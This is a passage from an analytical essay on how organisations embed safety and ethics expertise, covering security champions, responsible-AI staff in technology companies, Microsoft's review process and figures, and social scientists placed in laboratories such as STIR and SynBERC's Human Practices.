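*Can Security Become a Routine?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2017) follows a software group during and after a visit by security consultants, who tested the group's product, reported the flaws they found and gave a training session. Afterwards, members of the group understood security better but worked much as before.

The software team that Poller and colleagues studied dealt with security flaws during stabilisation, when it fixed problems in existing code, but didn't change how it developed new features. The researchers report that security remained intangible in feature development. Team members agreed that something needed to change, yet defended the organisational structure that prevented it.

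This is one group, and its visitors were consultants, not champions. A champion would have stayed after the training and could have raised security when the team planned its next feature. But a champion has no more authority over the plan than any other developer. If managers judge the team by the features it delivers, the champion has to persuade colleagues to spend time on work that earns them little credit.

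The case also fits the idea of decoupling quite well, because the visit would have looked like a success to an evaluator who tested the developers' knowledge but not to one who looked at how they planned features.

### Volunteers and appointees

Volunteers are likely to be keener than people whose manager picked them. Miech and colleagues define champions as people who generally have an intrinsic interest in the change and work hard for it without needing recognition or pay. This makes the evidence a bit circular, because an appointee who does nothing may not count as a champion. Santos and colleagues define champions more broadly, to include both volunteers and appointees.

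Neither review reports a trial that compared volunteers with appointees. The British neonatal units used volunteers and the sepsis unit appointed its nurses, but the studies differed in too many other ways to compare the two approaches. If a company relies on volunteers, the teams least interested in safety are the least likely to produce one. Appointing someone in those teams fills the role but may not change what the team does.

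A company could learn more by asking every team for volunteers, then randomly choosing which of the willing teams get a champion this year and which get one next year. The results would apply only to teams with a volunteer, but most companies would start with those teams anyway.

### Protected time

Protected time is the part of a champion's week that the company reserves for the role. Without it, champions have to do the work on top of a full job, and they tend to drop it first when a deadline approaches. The English knowledge brokers had this problem when urgent hospital work pulled them back to their old duties. Security champions face a similar risk, because their team is busiest in the weeks before a release, when missing a flaw matters most.

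Reserving time for champions only helps if their managers also reduce their other work. Otherwise, a champion who is promised half a day a week for the role has to work longer hours to use it. This would be easy to check by asking champions how many hours they spent on the role last month and what work their manager took away.

Champions are often described as cheap, mainly because nobody adds up their hours. In a company with 40 software teams, one champion per team working half a day a week adds up to 20 working days a week, or four full-time jobs. The company could instead hire four security specialists and place them in the teams with the riskiest products. Santos and colleagues make the same general point about clinicians' time, which hospitals could use for other ways of improving care.

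Neither review gives results for champions with and without protected time. I would still expect it to matter, but the amount is a guess.

### One champion or several

A single champion may be enough for some changes. Miech and colleagues describe an infection-prevention study in which one well-placed person could introduce a new technology, but changing behaviour required several champions because different professions had to cooperate. By this logic, one engineer could add an automatic safety test to a team's software, but getting the team to delay a release when the test fails would also require support from product managers and executives.

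Other studies in the review suggest that champions at different levels do different jobs. One found that hospitals needed champions among executives and department managers as well as frontline clinicians. Another found that a health programme for firefighters needed both an enthusiastic local champion and a fire chief who allowed it in order to succeed. The chief didn't have to promote the programme much, but could have blocked it.

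A comparison of 22 US veterans' hospitals found four combinations of conditions that were associated with success in a weight-management programme. One was an active physician champion together with low accountability to the hospital's leaders. Perhaps a committed champion can make up for leaders who pay little attention, which is different from overcoming leaders who are opposed.

*'It depends'*, an overview of 86 systematic reviews, notes that Flodgren and colleagues could not say whether a team of opinion leaders works better than a single leader.

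### When the champion leaves or takes over the subject

An Indian neonatal unit provides some evidence of what can happen when champions leave. From January 2010 to July 2011, two champions promoted breastfeeding and skin-to-skin contact between mothers and babies by training nurses and showing mothers videos. After a year of transition, the unit had no champions from August 2012.

In the period without champions, a baby's odds of receiving skin-to-skin care were about half what they had been, and the average time fell by nearly an hour and a half a day. Breastfeeding did not change significantly. The study covered one unit and had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes. But skin-to-skin care seems to have depended on the champions, while breastfeeding seems either to have become routine or never to have depended on them.

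The same could happen to contact between teams. In the first section's invented example, an engineering team lost all its new ties to the safety group when the champion left. A deputy who attends the same meetings would preserve some of those ties, but this would take more of the engineers' time.

A champion who stays can cause a different problem. Developers who might each have thought a little about security before the appointment can send every question to the champion and stop thinking about it, especially if, like the Fatalists in operations, they already see it as somebody else's job. The central team may also stop talking to anyone else in the group. The champion's calendar would then show regular meetings with the central team, even though most of the group had less contact with it than before.

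Staff did worse with champions in only one study in the review by Santos and colleagues, a survey of US cystic fibrosis centres. Centres that reported a designated champion were less likely to follow a guideline on helping patients' parents to stop smoking. Other staff may have left the subject to the champion, or centres that were already struggling may have been more likely to appoint one. A single survey can't show which explanation is right.

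A company could look for signs of this by counting how many security or safety questions come from people other than the champion, before and after the appointment. If that number falls, the team is relying on the champion instead of paying attention itself. Rotating the role would spread the knowledge, but each new champion has to build relationships. That took one interviewee in the English partnerships about a year, so a company that changed its champions every year might replace them just as they were becoming useful.

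## Responsible-AI staff and champions in technology companies

Technology companies have champions too, and also employ people whose main job is responsible AI, the name many companies give to work on fairness, safety, privacy and accountability in AI products. These specialists often belong to a central team and have to influence the product teams that build and release the products. Four interview studies describe how they try to do this, and Microsoft has published a fairly detailed account of its own arrangements.

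### Four interview studies

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examines how companies organise responsible-AI work and what would make it easier. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes what happens when ethics staff try to get their advice adopted. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) covers how people in different jobs work together on fairness. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) focuses on relations between ethics staff and product teams.

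| Study | Participants | Organisations | Period | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | 19 | Late 2019 | People in eight types of job, 11 of them doing this work as volunteers |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Not given | Observation in 2022, then interviews | Mostly ethics staff, plus four people in machine learning without that focus |
| Deng and colleagues | 23 | 17 | Published June 2023 | Staff who had already worked on fairness with people in other jobs |
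| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 | 8 | February–July 2023 | US staff who worked on the ethics of AI products |

Together, the studies cover at most 100 people, and possibly fewer, because all four teams found some participants through referrals and some people could have taken part in more than one study. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements. The interviews may underrepresent people who had the most to lose by talking, or overrepresent those with the most complaints.

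Almost all the participants were on the ethics side. A product manager might describe the same meeting as a late request from someone who didn't understand the product. The interviews took place between late 2019 and mid-2023 and mostly concerned fairness and similar harms, so they are better evidence about that period than about teams that test today's models for dangerous capabilities.

### Persuasion without authority

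Suppose a new photo feature might work badly for people with dark skin. Before launch, a specialist has to learn that the feature exists, find out who owns the model, get access to it, run a test and convince the product manager to fix any problem. If she has no formal authority, the product team can delay her at every step.

Even getting information about a product, or access to it, can be hard. Ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that they relied on personal relationships to find out what product teams were planning, and that teams sometimes kept release dates secret. One participant couldn't get access to a version of the product that matched what customers would use, and had to write programs to collect the product's outputs from outside.

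Specialists then have to work out whom to convince. An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Dave asked around to learn who had the most influence in a team before he presented his results. Another, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product instead. A third, Ayesha, needed engineers' help but worried about messaging them too often. Most product staff were friendly but didn't have time to make changes.

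Ethics staff often got access because somebody on the product team happened to care. Both Ali and colleagues and Ahlawat and colleagues found that specialists worked most with teams that were already interested, and Ali and colleagues add that some specialists gave up on the other teams. Because of this selection effect, a company could report a steady rise in contact between ethics staff and product teams while the team with the riskiest product had none.

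A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI or ethics team at their company. Six people are far too few to estimate how common this is, but their replies are a reason not to rely on what ethics staff say about their own visibility.

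### Launch dates, metrics and reorganisations

Product managers control much of the time and money a fix requires, and companies judge them by launches. Specialists told Ali and colleagues that they were most effective when teams consulted them during product design. Many teams came to them only after training the model, when a serious change would delay the launch. Ahlawat and colleagues describe the quick fixes that can result. One company added a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of a new product, and the list broke other systems.

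Metrics cause a related problem, because a product team can show that a feature brought in more users, but a specialist can rarely show how many people a warning protected. Some specialists therefore express fairness as a number. A product manager in the study by Deng and colleagues scored each model feature from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those with no fairness analysis, because engineers "just don't like low scores". Others used numbers while admitting that the numbers left out much of what fairness means.

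Ahlawat and colleagues call the overall result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Specialists can usually get support for work that reduces legal risk or improves the product for many users, but they struggle to get it for work on harms that affect a small group and have no legal consequences. Presenting ethics as product quality may therefore increase contact between the two sides while narrowing what they discuss.

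Reorganisations can undo this effort. One intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had had three bosses in three months, so he couldn't learn what earlier staff had tried. A reorganisation can break dozens of working relationships at once even if everyone keeps their job, because the product managers who used to answer a specialist's messages now work on something else.

Still, some of the contact became joint work. One data scientist in the study by Deng and colleagues worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness measures through real situations in their healthcare products. A designer ran workshops where colleagues compared how they judged fairness, and said people started to collaborate once they understood one another's goals. When the designer later scheduled another workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer in the last one.

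### Who bears the career risk

A specialist who delays a feature's launch may have prevented serious harm, but has nothing to show at a performance review that compares with an engineer's on-time launch. Volunteers are in a worse position because the work isn't officially part of their job. Rakova and colleagues report that many volunteers in one team struggled to fit it into their performance evaluations. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were close to release.

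Companies can benefit from this work without paying for it. An engineer at a small start-up told Deng and colleagues that she had written an introduction to AI fairness in her spare time. It became standard material for new employees, but she said leaders usually overlooked the effort such documents took.

Objecting to a launch is riskier for ethics staff than writing a guide. Dave, who had started one company's work on AI ethics, left because he expected to have to be the whistleblower if something went wrong and saw nothing in place to protect him. He told Ali and colleagues that ethics staff sometimes had to tell teams to cancel a launch, even though the staff were too junior to make such decisions.

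Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed thought this pressure fell hardest on co-workers from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported. The engineer who wrote the fairness guide, a woman of colour, was also uncomfortable lecturing colleagues on why fairness mattered.

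These are mostly accounts of perceived risk. Several people in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues lost their jobs shortly before or after their interviews, but companies were cutting costs more generally at the time. To measure the actual risk, a company could compare the promotion and dismissal rates of ethics staff and champions with those of similar colleagues. The perception matters even if it is exaggerated, since people who expect to suffer for raising problems will probably raise fewer of them.

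### Microsoft's office and its champions

Microsoft has given its responsible-AI staff more formal backing than most of these interviewees had. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a central Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, and gives guidance on sensitive uses. The office reports to the board of directors. A separate council of senior leaders, headed by chief technology officer Kevin Scott and president Brad Smith, provides direction and executive support.

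Each division has a corporate vice-president and a division lead for responsible AI. Below them, each organisation in the division has one or more lead champions, who direct a team of champions. The champions advise colleagues, act as the contact point for teams building AI systems and review those teams' impact assessments, which set out a system's possible harms. Reviewing the assessments gives them a more formal role than security champions usually have.

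The process begins during design, when engineers register their project in an internal tool and name the champion who should review it. Before release, they have to describe the data, the possible harms and what they have done about those harms. Specialists from the central office, security, privacy and other teams also review projects that involve generative AI or sensitive uses. Using the tool is now mandatory.

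In principle, this solves two of the problems described in the interview studies. Specialists don't need personal contacts to discover that a project exists, and a champion can get involved before the design is final. One champion says the tool is a good way to "pull AI champions into the design phase". Microsoft also includes responsible AI in mandatory employee training, so its product managers should at least have heard of it.

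But the account mainly covers Microsoft Digital, the company's internal IT organisation, which helped develop the tool. Its examples include one AI agent that reports burnt-out lights and another that tells employees where to get teriyaki for lunch. Delaying the lunch agent by a month would do Microsoft very little harm. A better test would be a product that the company was hurrying to release before a competitor.

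Microsoft says its teams have come to see the process as an extra set of eyes from a trusted partner. Its evidence is quotations from employees, several of whom help run the process, and it gives no example of a review that changed a product. It also does not say how much time champions get for the role or whether the role counts towards promotion. These details matter because a champion may have to criticise the work of colleagues in the same organisation, perhaps under the same manager.

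The interview studies can't confirm or contradict Microsoft's account. Some participants may well have worked there, but the researchers kept most employers anonymous.

### What Microsoft's figures count

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses from July 2025 to June 2026. In the same period, it carried out pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day.

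Of the report's headline figures, these come closest to measuring interaction, but they count reviews, not contact between people. Each of the 2,500 reviews could have taken an hour of a specialist's time or 20 hours, and the published count would be the same. At one hour each, the reviews would take 2,500 hours, or less than two full-time jobs at 1,800 hours a year, and would leave time for little more than reading a form. At 20 hours each, they would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 full-time jobs, and would allow several meetings and a round of tests per review.

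Microsoft also reports that about 30% of the sensitive-use cases came from members of its responsible-AI community who build custom systems for customers. That is at least 135 cases. These staff may handle the riskiest projects or be unusually good at referring them. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many projects each part of the company started and how many of those it should have referred.

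More than 3,000 engineers attended internal workshops on how attackers could misuse AI agents. By the first section's standard, this shows that people met, although engineers can attend a large workshop without speaking to a specialist.

Microsoft could produce better evidence with little extra work because its tool already logs every project. It could publish the share of reviews that included a conversation, the share that led to a change before release, and how often teams contacted their champion again when no rule required it. The last figure would be particularly informative because people seldom seek a second meeting unless they expect it to be useful.

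### A closed team at Microsoft and focal points at IBM

Microsoft also had a separate Ethics and Society team, which it reduced and then closed by March 2023, after most members had moved to other teams. Critics could reasonably see this as a loss of specialist capacity, but the effect on how the company's units interact is less obvious.

A specialist who moves into a product team may talk to engineers more and keep contacts from the old team. But the new manager may want features, and the specialist no longer works near the colleagues who used to share difficult cases. Meta's later dispersal of its own responsible-AI team could have had the same mixed effects. A year after such a move, researchers could ask each former member how much time they still spent on ethics and which product teams still came to them for advice.

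The Office of Responsible AI and its champions outlasted the Ethics and Society team. Their written duties and place in the release process may have helped, since a company that closes such an office has to decide who will do its reviews, while the loss of optional advice is less noticeable.

IBM also has a central AI ethics board, with "focal points" who connect it with the business units. Much like Microsoft's champions, they are local contacts for people who may never deal with the board themselves.

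A useful comparison of the companies would need to cover how many product teams each champion or focal point serves, how many hours they have for the role, and what happens to the cases they refer. Job titles are a poor basis for deciding which company does better, and a count of cases that reached IBM's board would have the same weakness as Microsoft's count of reviews.

### Does compulsory review bring teams together?

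The best argument for compulsory review is that product teams have to come to ethics staff, who no longer have to seek them out. At one company in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, review was optional at first, and ethics staff had to go "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. It later became a required step before release, alongside reviews of privacy, accessibility and security. Product teams then knew that somebody would ask about possible harms, so they had to consider those harms in advance.

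Deng and colleagues spoke to a data scientist whose company had rejected their fairness checklists several times. A colleague then suggested adding fairness questions to the privacy assessment that every team already had to complete before a launch. The data scientist said this led a growing number of people from other teams to get in touch about working on fairness. This is one person's account, and interest may have been rising anyway, but the response suggests that at least some people paid attention to the questions.

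Critics reply that people will simply learn to fill in the form. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues in his research on privacy that companies can produce policies and paperwork that look like compliance but protect users very little. Regulators and courts may then accept the paperwork as evidence that the company obeyed the law.

One of their interviews supports this worry. An applied scientist joined the review of a high-priority product three months before its release and was told that it didn't matter what the ethics staff found or thought. The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The ethics specialists and the product team did interact, and the specialists won a compromise. The product team accepted stricter limits on some parts of the system but kept the feature that worried the specialists most.

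Ethics staff who spoke to Ali and colleagues had mixed views on checklists. They didn't expect a checklist to fix a product by itself, but thought it could alert an expert who would then have a proper conversation with the team. Only a few said their own company had a formal process of this kind, in which an assessment early in development sent sensitive projects to a committee for approval, and they mostly liked it.

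Much therefore depends on what happens after a team submits the form. The review seems most likely to become mere form-filling if engineers can answer every question without help, if reviewers have too many cases to read closely, or if it begins after the launch date is fixed. Some companies avoid at least part of this problem. A few of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed described senior leaders who read the documents in detail and asked whether teams had picked only flattering data.

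Compulsory review can also displace other work. Some participants in that study complained that their teams had shifted towards legal compliance work and had less time for problems such as explaining a system's decisions to its users. Product teams might stop consulting specialists informally if they know a review is coming.

Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a simple check on whether reviews affect decisions. A company that measures bias in each update could record how often the result exceeds its limit and managers approve the update anyway. If 40 updates exceeded the limit in a year and managers approved 38 of them unchanged, the review would be close to a formality, even if it had led to many meetings.

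To find out whether reviews increase contact, a company could introduce them division by division in random order, as it could with champions. It should count only contact beyond the review itself, because the reviews would otherwise raise the total by definition.

### Leaders and promotion

Compulsory review depends on senior leaders because a central team can't impose it alone. Ahlawat and colleagues concluded that leaders' support matters more for new procedures than for new technical tools. An ethics engineer can build a testing tool with one willing product team, but needs an executive to make every team use it. Leaders' support also brought some teams more staff and money for new data.

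This support is fragile if it comes from one executive who may leave or change priorities. It can also be too general to help in an argument. One former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back the team when it got in the way of a launch. Microsoft's council has very senior leaders, which probably helps champions be heard. It is harder to know what those leaders do when a champion objects to an important product.

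There is less evidence on promotion. The studies consistently describe companies that reward launches, revenue or user numbers more than ethics work, but none compares companies with different promotion rules. The closest thing to a test comes from the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, in which some participants said that formal arrangements with product teams, including shared performance goals, helped them get consistent engagement. Shared goals would plausibly help because the product manager also gets credit for a fix, but the teams that agreed to them may already have been the most cooperative.

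On this evidence, compulsory review is probably the most dependable way to start contact between specialists and product teams, because it reaches teams that would never volunteer. However, it gives them no reason to do more than the minimum, while promotion criteria might. A company could use both by making review compulsory and asking specialists to comment on product managers' cooperation when those managers are considered for promotion. Product managers might then become more polite without becoming more open, so the company would still need to check what changed in the products.

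Legal requirements can sometimes push responsible-AI work through when leaders won't. One participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any number of unhappy executives. Another said it was virtually impossible to get a fairness problem fixed if it carried no near-term legal risk and fixing it would clearly hurt the product.

Some people want specialists themselves to have the power to block a launch. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference, several groups recommended that people at many levels of a company should be able to stop an AI system. A product manager who knows that a specialist can block the launch has a reason to consult the specialist early, while changes are still easy to make. But the manager also has a reason to reveal as little as possible, so a veto would work best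 where specialists can already see what the team is building.

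## Social scientists placed in laboratories

Responsible-AI staff are colleagues of the engineers they advise, but some universities have placed an outsider, usually a philosopher or social scientist, in a research laboratory to discuss the wider consequences of the work with the people doing it. Two US projects that began in the 2000s took different approaches. Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), led by Erik Fisher at Arizona State University, sent visitors who mostly asked questions. The Human Practices group, led by the anthropologist Paul Rabinow, was part of a synthetic-biology centre and wanted its members to be full partners in the centre's work.

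Congress had encouraged this kind of project in its 2003 nanotechnology law, which called for research on ethical and environmental concerns to become part of nanotechnology research itself. Fisher noted in a 2006 poster, *Integrating Societal Concerns into Nanotechnology Research*, that there was no clear precedent for how to do this.

### Four questions about a current decision

People usually try to steer a technology through funding at the start or regulation at the end. Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham argue in *Midstream Modulation of Technology* that funders often have to decide too early to foresee the consequences, while regulators often act too late to have much effect. STIR tries to influence the many choices researchers make between those stages about how to do their work.

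The embedded scholar watches researchers at work, attends laboratory meetings and regularly sits down with individual researchers to talk through a decision they currently face. The conversation covers four things:

- **Opportunity:** what problem or choice has come up?
- **Considerations:** which goals, limits and worries matter?
- **Alternatives:** what else could the researcher do?
- **Outcomes:** what did the researcher choose, or what might follow from each option?

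The scholar writes up the answers and brings them back to later meetings for the researcher to correct. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2011) describes how this can change a decision. Over several weeks, researchers tend to mention more considerations, including ethical and environmental ones, and may notice alternatives they had missed. Occasionally, these considerations and alternatives together lead a researcher to do something different.

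The questions don't have to sound ethical. Asking a biologist whether she will repeat a test can lead to a discussion of money and time, then of what her supervisor expects and how much evidence a claim needs.

### From ferrocene to ferrofluid in Colorado

Fisher developed the procedure during a 33-month study at the University of Colorado in Boulder. According to a summary of the study, *nanotechnology and society*, he worked with three graduate engineering researchers for twelve weeks. Roop Mahajan, a mechanical engineer at the university, was one of his advisers.

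The researchers had a lot of influence over technical decisions but thought societal concerns were the group leader's responsibility. They could easily name benefits of their research but struggled to name possible harms. Fisher (2008), in *Laboratory Engagements*, recalls some early resistance, including the objection that "it's not our job".

One researcher wanted to grow carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, inside a fibre. When Fisher went through the considerations with him, he said that nobody knew whether this had any application, but that it seemed worth trying. The fibre's small size was an obstacle. He also needed a catalyst to start the growth, and could think of only one, an iron compound called ferrocene. Ferrocene was messy, and the experiment with it failed. He then suggested ferrofluid, a liquid containing magnetic particles, to avoid using ferrocene, and the experiment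 began to work.

The same researcher also changed how he disposed of materials, modified his equipment and drew up safety rules. Fisher had tried only to make the researchers aware that they could change their decisions. He reports that all three became more aware, but only one changed his practices.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Fisher. A researcher whose catalyst has failed will look for another anyway, so he might have arrived at ferrofluid without Fisher. The new disposal method and safety rules are somewhat better evidence of Fisher's influence, because the failed catalyst would not have required them.

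The researcher's PhD dissertation, dated August 2007, used ferrofluid as the catalyst. The twelve weeks must have ended by November 2006, when Fisher and Mahajan presented their results, so the change of catalyst lasted in some sense. But the researcher had good reason to keep a catalyst that worked. The dissertation's abstract does not show whether he or anyone else still followed the safety rules.

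### Delft and Tempe

Schuurbiers (*What happens in the Lab*, 2011) repeated the procedure at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands in autumn 2008 and at Arizona State University in spring 2009. He stayed 12 weeks at each site and spent 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory. At each site he worked closely with two PhD students in molecular biology. Two others served as controls, and he interviewed them only at the beginning and end.

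The controls add little evidence. Each belonged to the same research group as one of the students Schuurbiers met regularly, so they could easily have heard about the discussions. He quotes from the controls' first interviews but does not compare how the two sets of students changed. With four students in each set, such a comparison could have detected only a very large difference.

The clearest change in practice came from a remark about gloves. Schuurbiers had noticed that researchers put on two gloves to protect themselves from a harmful chemical, then opened a cupboard without taking one off. When he mentioned this at the last group meeting he attended, the group argued heatedly about safety rules, especially the rule on lab coats, which hardly anyone wore. A few days later he heard, without having asked, that several members were wearing theirs again. One had expected to raise eyebrows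 by wearing a lab coat, but decided to do it after seeing a colleague in one, because there would be two of them.

Schuurbiers points out that the regulations alone had not got people to wear lab coats. His talk, rather than going through the four questions with anyone, is the most likely cause of the change, given its timing and that the researcher mentioned it. An outsider told the whole group what he had seen, and people who already thought they should wear lab coats found out that others agreed. An AI company could try this fairly cheaply by asking a safety specialist to sit with a team for a few weeks and then describe its habits to the whole team.

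The private meetings were better at bringing out doubts. One Delft student was choosing between a human gene and a mouse gene to insert into a microorganism. He discussed only technical matters with his supervisors, but he told Schuurbiers that he also had moral reservations about putting "a piece of human in a micro-organism". He already preferred the mouse gene, so the conversation probably didn't change the decision. A safety specialist who heard a similar doubt from an engineer would need a way to pass it on without losing the engineer's trust.

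Schuurbiers distinguishes two kinds of learning. In first-order learning, people get better at what they already want to do, for example by working more safely or planning better. In second-order learning, they question the goals and assumptions behind the work. For instance, the students argued that demands for social relevance would hold science back, although most of the projects relied on private funders who wanted practical applications. When he pressed them on how a funder should then choose between projects, they began to see the tension.

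Schuurbiers found that students were willing to have broader discussions only once the meetings had helped with their own research. One student noticed from a diagram of his work that he had taken on too many lines of research. Another found a calculation error while preparing to explain himself, though he was also preparing a talk for a work meeting. Schuurbiers does not claim that the broader discussions led to visible changes in practice.

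### The multi-laboratory programme

In STIR's main programme, ten doctoral students, including Schuurbiers, each studied two laboratories. The programme tested whether the Colorado results would hold in a wide range of laboratories and with less time and labour (Fisher and Guston, 2012, *STIR*). Others carried out further studies, and the award summary on Grantome reports 30 studies in 13 countries. Each stay ideally lasted 12 weeks.

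The two laboratories in each pair did research in similar fields but in different places, usually different countries, and both hosted the scholar. Comparing them can therefore show how local conditions affect a visit, but not what would have happened without one. If STIR had randomly chosen which laboratory in each pair went first, the other could have served as a control while it waited.

Some of the scholars recorded changes in what the laboratories did. Paul Ellwood followed a researcher who was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. The researcher had found nothing in the wet part of the cycle, so he switched to the dry part, an idea that had come up in an earlier session with Ellwood. The dry part was much more revealing. Shannon Conley reported that a genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients. The newsletter is more relevant to bringing groups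 together because it opened a channel to people outside the laboratory.

More often, the scholars recorded changes in how people talked. The director of one laboratory told Conley, "We don't really make decisions around here." A participant in the same study later exclaimed that something he was doing really was a decision. In Colorado, the graduate researchers had left societal concerns to their group leader. If students leave these concerns to directors who don't believe that they make decisions, nobody will deal with them.

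The scholars recorded nearly all of this themselves. Fisher and Guston also ran the programme, and Fisher mentored all ten students. Several examples are more convincing because they include the researchers' own words, but the scholars chose which words to report. Interviews with the laboratory researchers by someone who had not taken part would have been better evidence.

There is also little evidence on whether the changes lasted. Schuurbiers reports news from a few days after his talk but gives no later count of lab coats. PhD students leave and new ones arrive, so within a few years most of the people who had met the scholar would be gone. A habit would then survive only if others had picked it up or the laboratory had made it a rule.

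### Human Practices at SynBERC

Synthetic biologists try to design living things from standard genetic parts, much as engineers build machines from components. The University of California, Berkeley, led the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), a centre for this work headed by Jay Keasling. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett the task in 2006 of designing a new way for the human sciences to work with biology there.

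The older model came from the Human Genome Project, which funded research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. Researchers in that programme mostly studied the likely consequences of the science and advised policymakers. In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, Rabinow and Bennett argued that ethicists, anthropologists and biologists were working on a shared field of problems, so collaboration had to involve more than observation, advice or oversight.

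This required much more of the biologists than STIR did. A biologist can answer a visitor's questions for an hour without changing their own work, but to treat an anthropologist as a partner, the biologist would have to let the anthropologist's views, on security risks for example, affect what the centre worked on.

The partnership did not develop as planned. In *Designing human practices*, Rabinow and Bennett (2012) begin with the principles they designed in 2006 and 2007, and by 2009 are drawing lessons from "discordancy". In a German review of the book, Anne Bundschuh describes one grievance, that it was taken for granted that the social scientists would understand the biologists' work, but the biologists were not expected to understand theirs. According to her summary, Rabinow and Bennett concluded that collaboration between such unequal partners would almost certainly fail without fundamental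 changes.

That is the view of the people who felt they had too little power. The biologists seem to have been unhappy too. An admirer of the book wrote in an endorsement on the Chicago Reference page that the experiment was "obviously not to the pleasure of their scientist partners", but this comment is second-hand and does not explain what displeased them. Keasling and his colleagues may have been unwilling to share control, as Rabinow and Bennett's conclusion suggests. They may also have wanted practical help with safety or regulation and felt they were getting anthropology instead. NSF, as the funder, could have had a similar complaint or thought that the biologists had not cooperated enough.

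These explanations would call for different remedies. The group needed more authority if the biologists would not share control, but a clearer agreement about its work might have helped more if they did not understand what the group was for. An account from only one side can't show which explanation is right.

### Why STIR had an easier time

| | STIR | Human Practices |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Laboratory directors agreed to host a scholar | NSF gave the group its task |
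| Contact | Regular meetings about current decisions, ideally for 12 weeks | Several years as part of the centre |
| Money | A grant separate from the laboratories' budgets | Part of an NSF-funded centre |
| Role | Asked researchers about their decisions | Sought a partnership in the work |

A director who invites a scholar has some reason to make the visit work. Even so, STIR's scholars often met reluctance at first, partly because researchers feared the scholars had come to enforce unhelpful ideas about ethics. Requiring an invitation also creates a selection effect, since the least willing laboratories would never have hosted a study. At SynBERC, the funder set the group's task, and some biologists may have seen it as a condition of the money.

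STIR's contact was brief but focused on what one person was doing that week. Human Practices had years for such contact, but an anthropologist and a biologist in the same centre won't necessarily discuss a particular experiment, and it is unclear how often they did.

Neither group seems to have controlled the laboratories' budgets. STIR's grant paid for the visitors, so hosts gave up little except time. At SynBERC, the biologists may have felt that Human Practices was using money that could have paid for experiments. Rabinow and Bennett had no obvious way to make the biologists take their advice.

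The difference in role probably mattered most, because asking questions doesn't threaten anyone's control over a project the way claiming to be a partner does. But the two efforts differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one difference. STIR also had a much easier target. Getting a few people to wear lab coats could count as a success for a STIR visit, but would have been very disappointing for Human Practices.

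The two camps were not hostile to each other. Rabinow was among the dissertation advisers of STIR's doctoral students.

### Do hosts absorb their visitors?

The worry about capture also applies to embedded scholars, even when their hosts don't pay them. Schuurbiers largely agrees. He calls the scholar a guest who depends on the hosts' approval and cannot let criticism disrupt good relations. When the two sides disagree strongly about values, the scholar has no authority to insist. The sociologist Brian Wynne had already warned that scholars in this position could become part of the power structures they ought to challenge. In his commentary on the Delft and Tempe study, Wynne also acknowledges that scholars in his field had long wanted ways to make science serve society's needs better.

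Someone who has to win over a laboratory by helping its research may be tempted to raise only the problems whose solutions the laboratory will like. The record gives this worry some support. The ferrofluid saved a research project, the lab coats protected the people who wore them, and the detergent study produced better results. The newsletter was mainly for people outside the laboratory, but it probably did the laboratory no harm. None of these changes required a laboratory to give up something it wanted. Fisher presents the benefit to research as a strength of the approach, and describes biophysicists at a workshop in Arizona who were sceptical until it gave them useful research ideas.

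Conley's experience shows how hard it is to tell whether a visitor is succeeding or being absorbed into the host laboratory. She began with almost no knowledge of genetics research, but her hosts came to regard her skill at one standard technique as exemplary. Fisher and Guston report that this won her hosts' trust and let her ask deeper questions. She later used what she had learned to help a scientist in her second laboratory get better results. But the more time visitors spend on their hosts' experiments, the less they have for questioning them. Some of the English knowledge brokers had the same problem when they did clinics' work for them.

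In reply, Fisher and colleagues argue that forceful attempts to redirect research often fail, because physical limits, money, institutions and earlier choices constrain it. They therefore aim for small shifts in decisions that researchers are making anyway. They say visible change is "not the immediate objective", because researchers first have to notice that they have choices. They never expected embedding to replace regulation or public debate.

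A social scientist's lack of power can be an advantage, because staff may speak more freely to a guest who can't give orders. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Fisher studied discussions about safety, staff feared that voicing concerns might trigger unhelpful orders from above. The Delft student's comments about the human gene fit this explanation, although his supervisors may simply never have asked him.

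The reply is a reasonable defence of modest aims, but it makes the method hard to prove wrong. A visit that changes nothing can still be counted as a success, because the researcher may have become more aware. A stricter test would count the times a researcher accepted a setback, such as a slower experiment or a lost result, to deal with a problem the visitor had raised. Embedded evaluators at AI companies could apply the same test to themselves, since a developer will readily fix a flaw that also makes its product worse.

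## OpenAI, Google and Meta move their safety teams

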